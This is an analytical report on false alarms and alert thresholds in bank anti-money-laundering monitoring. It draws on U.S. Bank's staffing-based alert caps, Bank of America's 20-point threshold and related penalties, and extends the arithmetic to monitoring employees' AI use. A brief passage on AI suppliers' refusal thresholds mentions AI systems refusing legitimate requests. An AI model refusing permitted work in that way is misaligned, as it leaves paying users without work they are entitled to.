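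The 91% describes seizures rather than alerts, and many of the owners had broken the law, so it is not the false-alarm share of a bank's structuring rule. Of 229 owners whose interviews the auditors read, 166 admitted deliberately keeping transactions under $10,000. The figure does show that a rule can find exactly the pattern its designers described and still mostly find people they weren't looking for. The government kept $17.1 million from 231 owners who, as far as the auditors could tell, had hidden neither crime nor taxable income. In October 2014 the IRS said it would stop pursuing such cases except in exceptional circumstances.

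FinCEN has told banks that amounts near $10,000 do not by themselves call for a report. In the same guidance, it expects banks to design their programmes to detect structuring, so they still look for such amounts. The guidance should therefore reduce reports more than alerts.

If the Treasury raises the thresholds for SARs and cash reports, it may also consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a FinCEN analysis which found that doubling both thresholds would have reduced banks' 2018 filings by 65% for cash reports and 21% for SARs. A structuring rule would have to change with the cash-report threshold. At $20,000, the rule would no longer flag the baker, but it might flag a used-car dealer who deposits $18,500 at a time.

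### The formula

The share of alerts that are right, which statisticians call precision, depends on the base rate *p*, the detection rate *d* and the false-positive rate *f*. Suppose a firm monitors *N* items. Of these, *N·p* are truly bad, and the detector flags *N·p·d* of them. The other *N·(1−p)* are innocent, and it flags *N·(1−p)·f* of those. Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts makes *N* cancel out:

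**precision = p·d / (p·d + (1−p)·f)**

The false-alarm share is 100% minus the precision. In the earlier example of 10,000 payments, *p* was 0.5%, *d* was 80% and *f* was about 3.6%. The formula gives a precision of 10%, which matches the 40 correct alerts out of 400.

People tend to leave *p* out when they judge a test, a mistake known as base-rate neglect. *10 Principles for Better Transaction Monitoring* (2025), an article from the operations research society INFORMS, gives the example of a disease that 1% of people have and a test that is 99% accurate. Suppose this means that the test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 99 of the 100 who are sick and 99 of the 9,900 who are healthy, so half of the people flagged would be healthy.

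The same arithmetic is easier to do in one's head with odds. The odds that an item is bad after an alert are the odds before any test multiplied by *d/f*. This ratio, called the likelihood ratio or Bayes factor, is one of the measures that INFORMS recommends for judging a red flag. A rule with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% multiplies the odds by 90, but if one item in 10,000 is bad, the odds after an alert are still only about 1 to 111.

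### An invented bank

Suppose a bank has 50,000 staff who each send 20 prompts to AI systems every working day, for a total of 1,000,000. Suppose also that 100 of these prompts are misuse, and that the bank's detector catches 90% of the misuse. These numbers are illustrative, because no bank has published real ones.

| False-positive rate | Correct alerts a day | False alarms a day | All alerts a day | Share that are right |
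|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | about 10,090 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | about 190 | 47% |

The detector in the top row correctly clears 99% of innocent prompts, but the bank would still need about 105 people working eight-hour days to review all its alerts at five minutes each. The detector in the bottom row would require two people.

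If the detector in the top row caught all 100 cases of misuse, the share of alerts that are correct would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Halving its false-positive rate would nearly double that share. Misuse is so rare that almost all alerts come from innocent prompts, so a small change in the false-positive rate affects the share more than a large change in the detection rate.

The formula also explains why a detector can do well in a vendor's test and badly at work. Developers often test on a set with many bad examples, because otherwise they would have too few to measure how often the detector catches them. If half of the test prompts are misuse, the top-row detector has a precision of 98.9%. In the bank, where one prompt in 10,000 is misuse, the same detector has a precision of 0.9%. A buyer should therefore ask for *d* and *f* separately and calculate the precision using its own estimate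 of *p*.

That guess may be far off. Precision in the middle row would fall from 8% to 0.9% if only 10 prompts a day were misuse, and rise to 47% if 1,000 were.

The bank can't work out *p* from its alerts, either. With careful reviewers it can estimate *f* quite well, but 90 correct alerts a day could mean 100 cases of misuse with 90% detected, or 900 cases with 10% detected. The bank would need below-threshold testing to tell the two apart.

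Splitting staff into groups, as AML monitoring does with customers, can help, but only if the bank then treats the groups differently. Suppose 5,000 of the staff handle client files, and they send 100,000 of the prompts and commit 60 of the 100 cases of misuse. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% for everyone, about 35% of the alerts on this group would be correct, compared with fewer than 4% of the alerts on other staff. Splitting alone would not change the bank-wide total of 90 correct alerts among about 1,090. To improve that ratio, the bank could, for example, require stronger evidence before raising an alert on the other 45,000 staff and accept that it will miss some of their misuse.

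### The AML record

Redhead's ranges, 70% to 95% for false alarms and 2% to 10% for alerts that become reports, come from a study for the SWIFT Institute, the research arm of the bank messaging network, and are less reliable than they look. For the false-alarm share, Redhead collected estimates that four consultancies (EY, PwC, Bain and McKinsey) published between 2010 and 2020, and interviewed people in the industry, who most often put it at 80% to 90%. The consultancies sell improvements to these systems, so they have a reason to publish high figures, and the interviewees gave estimates rather than counts.

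The two ranges also don't add up to 100%, and they don't have to. Redhead counts an alert as false if investigators find it neither unusual nor suspicious. Some alerts are unusual enough not to count as false but still don't lead to a report, perhaps because the bank reviews the customer's file again instead.

The share of alerts that become reports differs widely between types of banking, which an overall average hides. In EY's figures, which Redhead cites, 14% of alerts in retail banking became reports, compared with 5% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets. A rule that flags repeated cash deposits can pick up suspicious activity in a high-street branch. Large, fast transfers are routine in capital markets, so a rule that flags them would also flag legitimate business.

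The firmest count comes from a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade body for large US banks, which asked 19 of its members about the previous year. *Getting to Effectiveness* reports that they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs, or about one report for every 25 alerts. The institute wants lighter rules and benefits from showing waste, but its members were counting their own files, and the result is well within Redhead's range.

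The figure of one in 25 only approximates the share of alerts that became reports, because several alerts can end up in one report and some reports begin with a bank clerk who noticed something rather than an alert. Respondents to the ACAMS survey estimated that monitoring systems started only about half of their meaningful investigations, staff referrals about a third, and checks on new customers the rest.

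The survey contains a second 4% figure, which is easy to confuse with the first. Among the banks that tracked enquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of SARs led to one. American Banker's *Is there a better way to fight money laundering* reported this as law enforcement following up on only 4% of the 640,000 reports, which omits both the median and the restriction to banks that tracked enquiries. Police can also read a report without contacting the bank, so enquiries don't measure everything they do with one.

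Structuring accounted for 18% of alerts at the banks that recorded alerts by type, and 3,545 of their structuring reports led to an enquiry. The institute's summary does not give the number of structuring reports, so the success rate of these rules is unknown.

The ACAMS survey counted any alert worth investigating as "productive", whatever the investigation found. That is partly why its average of 24% productive alerts seems more encouraging. A few respondents with rates above 50% also pulled the average up. More than half estimated 10% or less, and a fifth estimated less than 3%.

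Staff referrals become reports much more often than software alerts do. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50% to 60% of referrals become reports, and several police officers and regulators found those reports more useful because they contained more detail. A cashier who refers a customer has already ruled out the obvious explanations, so the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of staff over software. Cashiers also can't see the thousands of payments that customers make without coming to the counter.

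According to Redhead, less than 0.005% of monitored transactions end in a report. If 2% to 10% of alerts become reports, at most about 0.05% to 0.25% of transactions raise an alert. This estimate is rough because one alert often covers several transactions, but it puts banks' rules close to the middle row of the table, where the invented bank's detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 8% of its alerts are right. Banks' rules seem to flag well under 1% of payments and still produce mostly false alarms, because laundering is rare among the payments they monitor.

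Banks also find it hard to improve their rules because they lack feedback. A European AML specialist told Redhead that customers ring up to complain about fraud, whereas "launderers don't leave a calling card."

### Where the 95% comes from

People in the industry often say that 95% of AML alerts are false, and the figure still appears in new research. Tariq and Hassani (2026), in *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation*, state that 95% of automatic alerts are false positives on average. They cite a blog post of "mind-blowing" statistics by Persona, a company that sells identity checks, rather than a bank's own records, although they work at the Dutch bank ING and at Eindhoven University of Technology.

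*End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* (Furst, 2017), a guest post on a software vendor's blog, gives an older version of the figure as a range, "90 to 95 percent", which it attributes to a PwC report. That report is probably the September 2010 PwC paper on tuning AML systems listed in Redhead's sources. If so, the "average" of 95% started as the upper end of a consultancy's range.

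The 95% figure may still be roughly right. The Bank Policy Institute counted one report per 25 alerts, which would mean about 96% of alerts were false if every alert that didn't lead to a report were false. But some of those alerts flagged activity that was odd and went unreported, so the count doesn't confirm the 95%. A firm comparing its AI monitoring with the banks' would do better to use the institute's ratio, which at least comes from a known year and a known group of banks.

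### Keywords and client data

Banks and brokers have also monitored their own staff's messages for years, which is closer to monitoring AI use than payment monitoring is. They usually search emails and chats for words and phrases on a list, which the industry calls a lexicon. Brokers are not allowed to promise customers a profit, so "guarantee" is an obvious word to include. But it also appears in messages about loan guarantees and hotel bookings, and in the standard footer of many investment emails, which warns that past performance does not guarantee future results. A firm can set the software to ignore standard footers, or to flag "guarantee" only when it appears near "return" or "profit". Each refinement removes some false alarms but may also cause the software to miss some real promises.

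No reliable figure exists for the share of keyword surveillance alerts that are false alarms. The figures from Redhead and the Bank Policy Institute cover only AML work, and firms have little reason to publish their own. We can only infer from the formula that the share is probably high, since real misconduct is rare and the words on the list are common.

A lexicon applied to prompts could raise false alarms because staff give AI systems whole documents to summarise. A 60-page contract can contain half the words on the list without the employee having written any of them. The software would need to treat the instruction and the attachment separately, as a reviewer would.

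To detect client data in prompts, firms can use the data-loss rules that many already apply to outgoing email. These rules look for text in a known format, such as a card number or an account number. British bank account numbers usually have eight digits, but so do dates written like 20261204, some invoice numbers and some part codes. If 2% of the invented bank's innocent prompts contain an eight-digit number, a rule based on format alone would raise about 20,000 false alarms a day.

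The bank could instead compare each number with a list of its real accounts. There are 100 million possible eight-digit numbers, so if the bank has five million accounts, a random number would match one of them 5% of the time. False alarms would fall to about 1,000 a day, which is the middle row of the table again. Requiring the client's surname in the same prompt would cut them much further. But every added condition also lowers the detection rate, and an employee who describes a well-known client's divorce without giving a name or number would set off none of these rules. (These figures are also invented, and real numbers in prompts are not random.)

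Even when a rule correctly identifies sensitive data, the employee may not have misused it. The Department of Veterans Affairs lets its staff enter patient information into two approved chat tools, so a rule that flagged every patient identifier in those tools would mostly flag people doing their jobs. An employee might also paste in their own account number while writing a letter about a mortgage. The rule needs to account for which tool the employee used and whose data it was, and it can't determine either from a pattern such as eight digits in a row. Classifiers, models trained to sort text by its meaning, can avoid some of these mistakes, and developers have measured the error rates of several.

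### Whether false alarms are a fair price

Defenders of these systems can argue that false alarms cost far less than misses, and their argument is stronger than the low percentages suggest. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends five minutes on each alert, reviewing the alerts in the worst row of the table costs the invented bank about $50,000 a day, or about $560 for each case of misuse in the queue. Leaking the balances of 200 clients could easily cost a bank more than that.

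A bank deciding whether to loosen a rule should compare the cost of a miss with the cost of each additional case the looser rule would find, not with the average cost per case. Suppose a strict setting produces 100 false alarms and 80 correct ones, and a loose setting produces 9,999 false alarms and 90 correct ones. The loose setting finds ten more cases but adds about 9,900 alerts, which works out to roughly $5,000 per additional case. That may still be worth paying to prevent a fraud, but probably not to catch someone who pasted a client's phone number into the wrong window.

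The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise misuse. With about 111 false alarms for each real case, some reviewers will miss real cases. A former investigator told Redhead that the first level of alert review was "like drinking from a fire hose", and the study found that people doing this work can become less sensitive to risk over time. Past some point, extra alerts could therefore reduce the number of cases a bank catches.

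False alarms also harm the people they flag, and that harm doesn't appear in the bank's budget. The shopkeepers in the IRS cases lost money, and most of them had no chance to explain before the seizure. An employee who is questioned about an innocent prompt loses less, but may use a personal phone next time, which the bank doesn't log.

The value of AML reports is also hard to establish. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on AML compliance. That is about $3,750 for each SAR, although the money also paid for much besides alerts and reports. FinCEN has cited a figure of more than 90% as evidence that the system works. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes much of this reporting, points out that this is the share of surveyed law enforcement officials who said they value the data. Cato is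 right that their approval doesn't show whether the reports are worth the cost, since officials receive them free and will naturally want more, but it doesn't follow from the officials' answers that the reports are useless.

A more promising argument for monitoring AI use is that prompts show intent more directly than payments do. The IRS had to interview people to find out why they kept their deposits under $10,000, whereas an employee who asks a chatbot to reword a letter so that an elderly client won't notice the exit fee has stated the purpose in the prompt. If many cases of misuse look like this, a detector that reads text could have a much better ratio of *d* to *f* than any rule about cash. This too is an inference, though a plausible one, and it is the main reason to expect AI use monitoring to work better than AML monitoring has.

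The advantage would apply to only some misuse. The private banker who pasted 200 clients' balances into a public chatbot had no bad intent to reveal. A request for 400 cheerful posts about a small company's shares could come from a marketing team or from a trader who wants to push up the price. Better evidence of intent also wouldn't change the base rate. If one prompt in 10,000 is misuse, even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would make about half or more of the alerts wrong.

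Staff whose job is to stop crime would be especially likely to set off false alarms. In a bank, the people who write most about money laundering, forged documents and deceiving the elderly probably work in compliance, fraud prevention and the legal department. An analyst who asks an AI system to tidy up a report on a suspected launderer would use almost every word that a rule against laundering looks for. The bank could avoid most of these false alarms by exempting those teams, but it would then have no such check on the employees who know its controls best.

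## Alert thresholds set to fit the number of reviewers

Raising an alert threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more bad items through. Banks are supposed to set the level based on their risks, but U.S. Bank based it on how many investigators it had. Bank of America kept a threshold for years after finding reportable activity below it in its own sampling.

### How a bank should set a threshold

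In their 2018 settlement, U.S. Bank's parent company and the Justice Department agreed on a short description of good practice. Managers should test alert thresholds against the bank's risks and write down why the thresholds are appropriate. Someone independent should check that the system works, and the bank should employ enough staff for its risks and transaction volume. This means a bank should set its thresholds according to risk before using them to decide how many staff it needs.

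The OCC gave more detailed instructions in a December 2024 order against Bank of America. Among other things, the bank must:

- document how it sets and changes its rules, thresholds and filters, including when it launches a new product;
- keep testing whether they suit its customers, products and locations;
- have someone independent validate the data, models and thresholds periodically;
- tell its board in writing whenever a faulty threshold or data feed kept potentially suspicious activity from further review;
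- record each decision not to file a SAR, with the key facts behind it.

The last item is stricter than the ordinary rule, since banks generally have no duty to document a decision not to file.

A bank can test its alert threshold by sampling activity on both sides of it. Suppose a system scores activity from 0 to 100 and the bank opens a case at 60. Each quarter, investigators review 200 random items that scored 60 to 64 and 200 that scored 55 to 59, without knowing which are which. If 16 of the higher-scoring items lead to reports (8%) and only two of the lower-scoring ones do (1%), the threshold is reasonable. If 14 of the lower-scoring items lead to reports (7%), the threshold is too high, because investigators would find nearly as much just below it. With 3,000 items a quarter scoring 55 to 59, the bank would be missing about 210 reports a quarter. If none of the 200 items just above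 the threshold lead to reports, it is too low, and the bank could raise it to free some reviewers while missing few reports.

Finding no bad items in a small sample is weak evidence that they are rare. Under the statistical "rule of three", if a random sample of *n* items contains no bad ones, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For a sample of 50, that is about 6%, which is higher than the 4% (one report per 25 alerts) that large banks counted among the alerts they reviewed.

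### U.S. Bank's monthly quota

In April 2004 U.S. Bank began using SearchSpace, a commercial monitoring system. One of its tools, the "Security Blanket", gave each transaction a monthly score for how unusual it was for that customer. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set this tool to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, whatever the scores. According to the Justice Department, the bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew.

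If unusual activity doubles, a fixed score threshold produces roughly twice as many alerts. A bank with a quota of 500 still gets 500 alerts, and the score needed to trigger one rises. The bank therefore overlooks more unusual activity in the months when there is more of it.

U.S. Bank also ran 22 detection rules, which it called queries, and capped the number of alerts from the six that raised the most. Another setting blocked new alerts on an account for 90 days after an alert, even if the earlier alert had led to a report. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) cites a limited review of three queries in 2013, which found that the 90-day block had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers set off alerts on wire transfers, though the count may include duplicates, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

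For much of this period the bank had 25 to 30 AML investigators. An AML employee wrote in internal notes that the number of query alerts the bank worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels", and called this "a risk item". In 2009 the compliance department's AML officer described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin".

The bank knew the caps were making it miss suspicious activity. From 2007, its AML staff took a small monthly sample of items that had fallen just below the alert threshold and investigated them as if they were alerts. By October 2009 they had tested 47 items that year, and 17 had led to a SAR. The AML officer's memo to the chief compliance officer gave this as 26%, but 17 of 47 is 36%. If the sample was random, the true rate was probably between 24% and 50%.

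The results then got worse. According to FinCEN, U.S. Bank's AML staff concluded in November 2011 that an average of 50% of the transactions they had tested over the past year had led to a SAR. The Justice Department reported a range of 30% to 80% across four queries, which is consistent with that average. The bank's investigators were therefore finding reportable activity in alerts it normally ignored about 12 times as often as large banks later found it in alerts they read.

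That comparison overstates how much the bank was missing overall, because the tests covered only items close to the alert threshold. When U.S. Bank later reviewed several six-month periods, it generated more than 24,000 new alerts and filed 2,121 late SARs, or about one for every 11 alerts. Some of those came from other failures, such as unmonitored money transfers by people who weren't customers, but the rate is still more than twice that at the large banks.

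Members of the committee that tuned the system wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank lacked the staff to investigate the extra alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the tests instead. According to the minutes, the reason was that a "majority" of the suspicious customers below the thresholds would eventually exceed them. The employee who proposed this argument admitted that it was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half had done so. The argument also didn't account for the delay, during which a launderer could keep using the account.

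A new AML officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the Security Blanket quota. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with fixed score thresholds, but chose scores that would produce about 500 alerts a month. The actual number ranged from 380 to 610. The thresholds were still a staffing limit, but anyone who saw only the settings, and not how the bank had chosen them, would have taken them for normal score-based thresholds.

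An independent validator might have asked about the alert caps. The OCC had recommended independent validation since 2008, but the employee who managed SearchSpace wrote the reviews himself and had a colleague sign them. He told the colleague that a proper outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and that "until we are forced to go there . . . you are sufficient." The OCC had also repeatedly warned the bank against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. The chief compliance officer discouraged newly hired officials from disclosing the caps and deleted mentions of the caps from a presentation for the chief executive.

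In about 2014, a consultant sampled 68 accounts that queries had flagged the year before but that fell below the alert limits, and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%). This is the best independent support for the bank's own tests, although unexplained activity isn't necessarily reportable. The look-backs on alert limits alone led to 1,528 late SARs covering more than $310 million, and they examined only part of the time the limits were in force.

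The February 2018 settlements totaled $613 million. The announced penalties add up to more because the agencies counted some payments toward more than one penalty. FinCEN's $185 million penalty, for example, required only $70 million in new money if the parent company paid what it owed under its agreement with prosecutors. The total also covers failures unrelated to the caps, including the bank's handling of a customer who ran an illegal payday lending scheme. FinCEN noted that it had already told the industry it considered staff-based caps on alerts reckless, and it later fined one of the bank's risk officers personally.

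### Bank of America's 20-point line

Bank of America applied a threshold later, after alerts had been raised. Its software, Event Processor, collected alerts from automated systems and referrals from employees, combined related ones into "event groups", and gave each group a risk score. Groups with 20 points or more became cases for investigators, and the rest were not investigated. Merrill Lynch, the bank's brokerage subsidiary, relied on the same system, as the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) explains.

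A group's score could rise as new events joined it, but each event "retired" after 13 months if the group had not become a case. Suppose a customer's odd cash deposits in January earn 12 points and a strange transfer the following January adds seven. (These points are invented, and the real scoring may not be a simple sum.) The group now has 19 points, which is still below the threshold. In February the deposits retire, and the transfer starts a new group with seven points. A ten-point event in March would bring that group to 17, although all three events together would have scored 29. A customer who does something suspicious once a year could stay below the threshold indefinitely.

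Employee referrals went into the same system. Referrals lead to reports far more often than software alerts do, so a referral that expired in a low-scoring group could be a serious loss. The SEC did not say how often this happened.

The bank and Merrill regularly sampled groups below 20 points and estimated the share that would lead to a SAR, which they called the SAR yield. From at least April 2020, the samples showed high yields for certain low-scoring groups, in some instances higher than for groups at or above 20 points. The bank didn't change the threshold until December 2023.

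U.S. Bank's tests showed that its alert threshold was too high. Bank of America's tests found more crime below the threshold than above it, which showed both that the threshold was too high and that the score ranked some activity in the wrong order. Lowering the threshold would help, but the bank could also have corrected the scores so that investigators spent their time on the more productive groups, which wouldn't have required any additional investigators.

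The SEC fined Merrill $7.5 million in June 2026 for SARs it failed to file between April 2020 and September 2024. The missing reports concerned hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions, some by people already named in earlier SARs. Merrill settled without admitting the findings. When it accepted the settlement, the SEC considered the lower threshold that the bank and Merrill introduced in December 2023 and the late reports Merrill filed after a retrospective review. It was the firm's third SEC settlement over unfiled SARs, after cases in 2017 and 2023. The SEC published neither the yields nor the number of missing SARs, so this case is harder to measure than U.S. Bank's.

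By then the OCC had acted against the bank itself. In its December 2024 order, the agency found a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for turning alerts into cases, and too few resources to investigate the opened cases. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the order imposed no fine, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofA Reaches Anti-Money-Laundering Consent Agreement With OCC* (2024).

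The fines came in October 2026, when the OCC imposed $750 million, its largest penalty ever. According to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), the bank had known for years that it was failing to pass potentially suspicious activity to investigators. It was still failing more than a year after the 2024 order. Lowering its threshold in December 2023 clearly hadn't solved the problem.

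FinCEN's penalty against Bank of America was $1.2 billion, but the OCC's $750 million penalty counts towards it, leaving $450 million. A separate $11.6 million sanctions settlement brings the total to the "more than $1.21 billion" in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Announces Record Enforcement Actions Against Bank of America*. The higher total in *Bank of America Hit With Over $1.96 Billion* (2026) counts the $750 million twice. The same article reports that the bank reported more than $5 billion of suspicious transactions late.

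Bank of America admitted to FinCEN that it had willfully violated the Bank Secrecy Act. In a civil case of this kind, "willfully" includes reckless disregard, so the admission doesn't establish that anyone meant to break the law. According to Akiva, in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*, the bank says it has invested billions in compliance and is "far along" in fixing the problems. Azhar, Basil and Schroeder (2026) reported the day after the fines, in *Bank of America says it has completed a lot of work*, that the bank had also moved staff to deal with the regulators' points.

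This threshold was probably also set, at least partly, to fit the number of reviewers. The OCC criticised the thresholds and the shortage of investigative resources together, and Akiva reports a Treasury finding that the bank put revenue first while minimising compliance resources. But the SEC gave no reason for the delay in changing the threshold, and this evidence is weaker than U.S. Bank's own memos.

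Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* presents the case as a warning to oversee monitoring technology and give investigators real power. Giving investigators power seems more important, because the sampling had found the problem by April 2020 but the bank did not change the threshold for years.

### The same choice at the invented bank

The invented bank from the previous section has 1,000,000 prompts a day, 100 of them misuse. Suppose it employs 20 reviewers and gives them ten minutes per alert, twice as long as before. Each reviewer clears 48 alerts in an eight-hour day, so together they clear 960. The current threshold produces about 1,090 alerts a day, so the queue grows by about 130 a day. A manager proposes a stricter threshold to reduce the number of alerts.

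| | Current threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Alerts a day | about 1,090 | about 570 |
| Misuse caught a day | 90 | 70 |
| Misuse missed a day | 10 | 30 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 8% | 12% |
| Reviewers needed | 23 | 12 |

The change would look like a success in the bank's internal reports because the queue would stop growing and a larger share of alerts would be correct. Only the number of missed cases would get worse, tripling from 10 to 30, and the bank has no record of those cases.

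Keeping the current threshold would take three more reviewers. At $60 an hour, they would cost $1,440 a day and let the bank catch 20 cases a day that the stricter threshold would miss, or $72 per case. If the bank would otherwise adopt the stricter threshold and cut its team to 12, keeping the current one would take 11 more reviewers (23 rather than 12), and each extra case would cost $264. Whether either amount is worth spending depends on the misuse, and the bank can't judge that without an estimate of how many cases the stricter threshold would miss.

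With one reviewer, below-threshold testing can show the bank what misuse it misses by moving to the stricter threshold. The move removes about 520 alerts a day, of which 20, or nearly 4%, are misuse. A reviewer sampling 48 of the removed alerts a day would find about 37 cases of misuse in a month of 20 working days, which is more than enough for this purpose.

The bank would learn almost nothing from the test about the ten cases that even the current threshold misses. They are scattered among nearly 999,000 other prompts, a rate of about one in 100,000. A reviewer reading 48 of these prompts at random each day could expect to find one case roughly every eight years. Sampling just below a threshold can show that it is too high, but it can't establish the overall detection rate when misuse is this rare.

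In AI use monitoring, a bank could partly get around this by having its compliance staff write realistic examples of past misuse, running them through the detector and counting how many it flags. That would estimate the detection rate directly, though only for the kinds of misuse the staff thought of. Combining planted examples with below-threshold samples should give a better picture than either alone.

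### Who sets the line for AI misuse

The comparison with AI here is inferred from how firms buy and run these systems, not measured. In a bank or hospital, compliance or IT security staff will usually control the threshold for monitoring employees, but the vendor of the monitoring tool will often have chosen the starting value. U.S. Bank's quota also began as a vendor's recommendation, and the bank kept a version of it for about nine years. An AI supplier's own staff decide which scores lead to a refusal, a review or a suspended account. A hospital that buys access to the model may have no say in these thresholds and may not know they exist.

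The person who sets the alert threshold may also be responsible for the review budget. At U.S. Bank, the chief compliance officer received both the results of the below-threshold tests and the requests for more staff, and could ignore both. A firm could reduce this risk by having someone outside the monitoring team run the tests and send the results to the board, much as the OCC has required of Bank of America.

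AI suppliers have another reason to set thresholds high. A bank's customer doesn't see an AML alert, but an AI system that refuses a legitimate request immediately annoys a paying customer. When the system refuses requests automatically, the number of refusals may be limited by customers' complaints rather than by the number of reviewers. A stockbroker whose analysts keep getting refusals can move to another supplier. Reducing refusals will often be the right response to complaints, but a supplier that counts only complaints won't learn about the requests its system should have refused and didn't.

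To judge a supplier's threshold, a customer would need to know how many items the supplier samples below it, what share of them turn out to be misuse, and when and why the supplier last changed the threshold. The number of accounts suspended is not enough, because it doesn't show how much misuse the supplier missed. A supplier has good reason to keep the exact threshold secret from people who might try to stay under it, but it could still publish the share of misuse in its samples, since that figure alone doesn't reveal the threshold.

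It is unclear how many AI suppliers, or firms monitoring their own staff, run below-threshold tests. Some may test without publishing the results. U.S. Bank and Bank of America both ran such tests for years, and the public learned the results from enforcement orders. An outsider can't tell whether a supplier tests privately or has never tested, so a regulated firm would have to ask for the results in its contract.

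Testing a threshold and correcting past misses are also harder with AI prompts than with payments. A sample of unflagged payments shows reviewers amounts and names, but a sample of unflagged prompts might include a nurse's question about her own pregnancy, so a firm would need strict rules on who may read it and might have to remove names first. U.S. Bank and Merrill could file late reports from their old records, but a firm that lowers its threshold can't find past misuse in prompts that a supplier has already deleted.

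Bank of America's 13-month limit probably has an AI counterpart too. If an employee copies out five clients' details every month, a system that judges each conversation separately, or adds up weak signals over only a few weeks, would treat this as a series of minor events. A longer period would catch more of these cases, but it would also mean keeping more private text for longer and letting old, innocent alerts count against people. Whatever period firms choose, they should review a sample of expired alerts to see what it misses.

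### Whether limited staff justify a limit on alerts

A bank that investigated everything remotely unusual would need far more staff than it could hire, and tired reviewers miss things. Banks therefore have to limit what they investigate, and they can reasonably consider their staff when setting that limit.

U.S. Bank had a respectable argument for at least one of its decisions, reducing Security Blanket alerts. It did so partly to free investigators for its queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. Under a risk-based approach, staff should move from a weak detector to a better one. But the bank also capped the queries, which weakened its argument.

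US policy has also moved towards letting banks choose which reports to prioritise. Gibson Dunn's *2025 year end developments in anti money laundering* (2026) describes recent FinCEN guidance as a signal that banks may focus on the reports most valuable to law enforcement. The high yields below the alert threshold do not show that every missing SAR would have been valuable, since police may never use many of the reports. A bank could argue that filing 1,000 fewer routine reports would harm nobody.

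But a bank making that argument has to know which reports it is giving up. U.S. Bank's caps excluded alerts based on volume and how recently an account had triggered one, neither of which measures a report's value to the police. Its wire team reviewed fewer than 100 of more than 57,000 flagged customers under a "triage" process that it didn't write down until the OCC asked in 2014. At Bank of America, some of the work above the cutoff was less productive than work below it, so a staff shortage can't explain the order in which investigators took cases.

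Limited staff also can't justify ending the tests. They took very little time, covering 47 items by October 2009 at a bank with around 30 investigators. A bank that can't hire enough people can keep sampling, record how much it is missing, and tell its board and its regulator. It can then ask for more money or stop offering the products that produce the most alerts. For over four years, U.S. Bank's managers had information on how much the bank was missing. Once the tests stopped, nobody had to keep explaining why half the sampled items warranted a report.

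Setting alert thresholds to fit the number of reviewers is easier to defend when a firm monitors its staff's use of AI than in anti-money-laundering monitoring, because no law sets a general duty to detect and report all AI misuse. A small hospital with one privacy officer may sensibly decide to review 20 alerts a day. It should still choose the 20 by likely harm, and have the officer read a few of the rejected alerts each week. If those turn out to be as serious as the 20, the hospital will have evidence to support a request for a second officer.

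## Machine scoring and automatic closing of alerts

A firm that can't hire more reviewers can have software do some of the reviewing, but banks have been slow to do this. El Harras and Salahddine cite a 2024 study which found that replacing rules with machine learning in transaction monitoring was still more an aspiration than a reality. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) describes how machine learning was first used in AML to rank the alerts from existing rules. A model picks out transactions by itself only in more mature systems.

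### What the models do

To build a ranking model, a bank starts with old alerts whose outcomes it knows and turns each into a row of numbers, such as the cash total, the age of the account and how many other accounts the money went to. A training program looks for combinations that separate the reported alerts from the closed ones. One common method builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The model gives every new alert a score between 0 and 1. Reviewers can start with the highest scores, and the bank can close the lowest ones unread, much as Bank of America left its low-scoring event groups alone.

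Other models look for unusual behaviour without learning from past decisions. An autoencoder, for example, is a neural network that compresses each transaction into a few numbers and then rebuilds it from them. The bank trains it on ordinary transactions, so it makes larger errors when rebuilding unusual ones, and the size of the error serves as the score. But unusual activity often has an innocent cause, and a customer who has just sold a house may well score higher than the florist with her nine cash deposits.

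Network models score accounts using the payments between them. Suppose six students each receive $900 from strangers and send $850 of it to the same freight company. None of the six accounts looks odd alone, but if accounts are drawn as points and payments as lines, they form a funnel. A graph neural network describes each account partly by the accounts it is linked to by payments. After two rounds of this, an account's score reflects activity two payments away. If the students use six different banks, no single bank has all the records needed to draw the funnel.

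Language models can read the customer's file, earlier analysts' notes and the bank's written policy. A cautious bank might use one to draft notes for analysts to read instead of typing their own. A bolder bank might let it recommend an outcome or close the alert itself. Moving from drafting notes to closing alerts probably matters more than which model the bank buys, because nobody reads the alerts that software closes.

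### The label problem

A ranking model needs a label, or recorded answer, for each example it learns from. In AML, the labels are mostly analysts' past decisions, which exist only for activity that someone reviewed.

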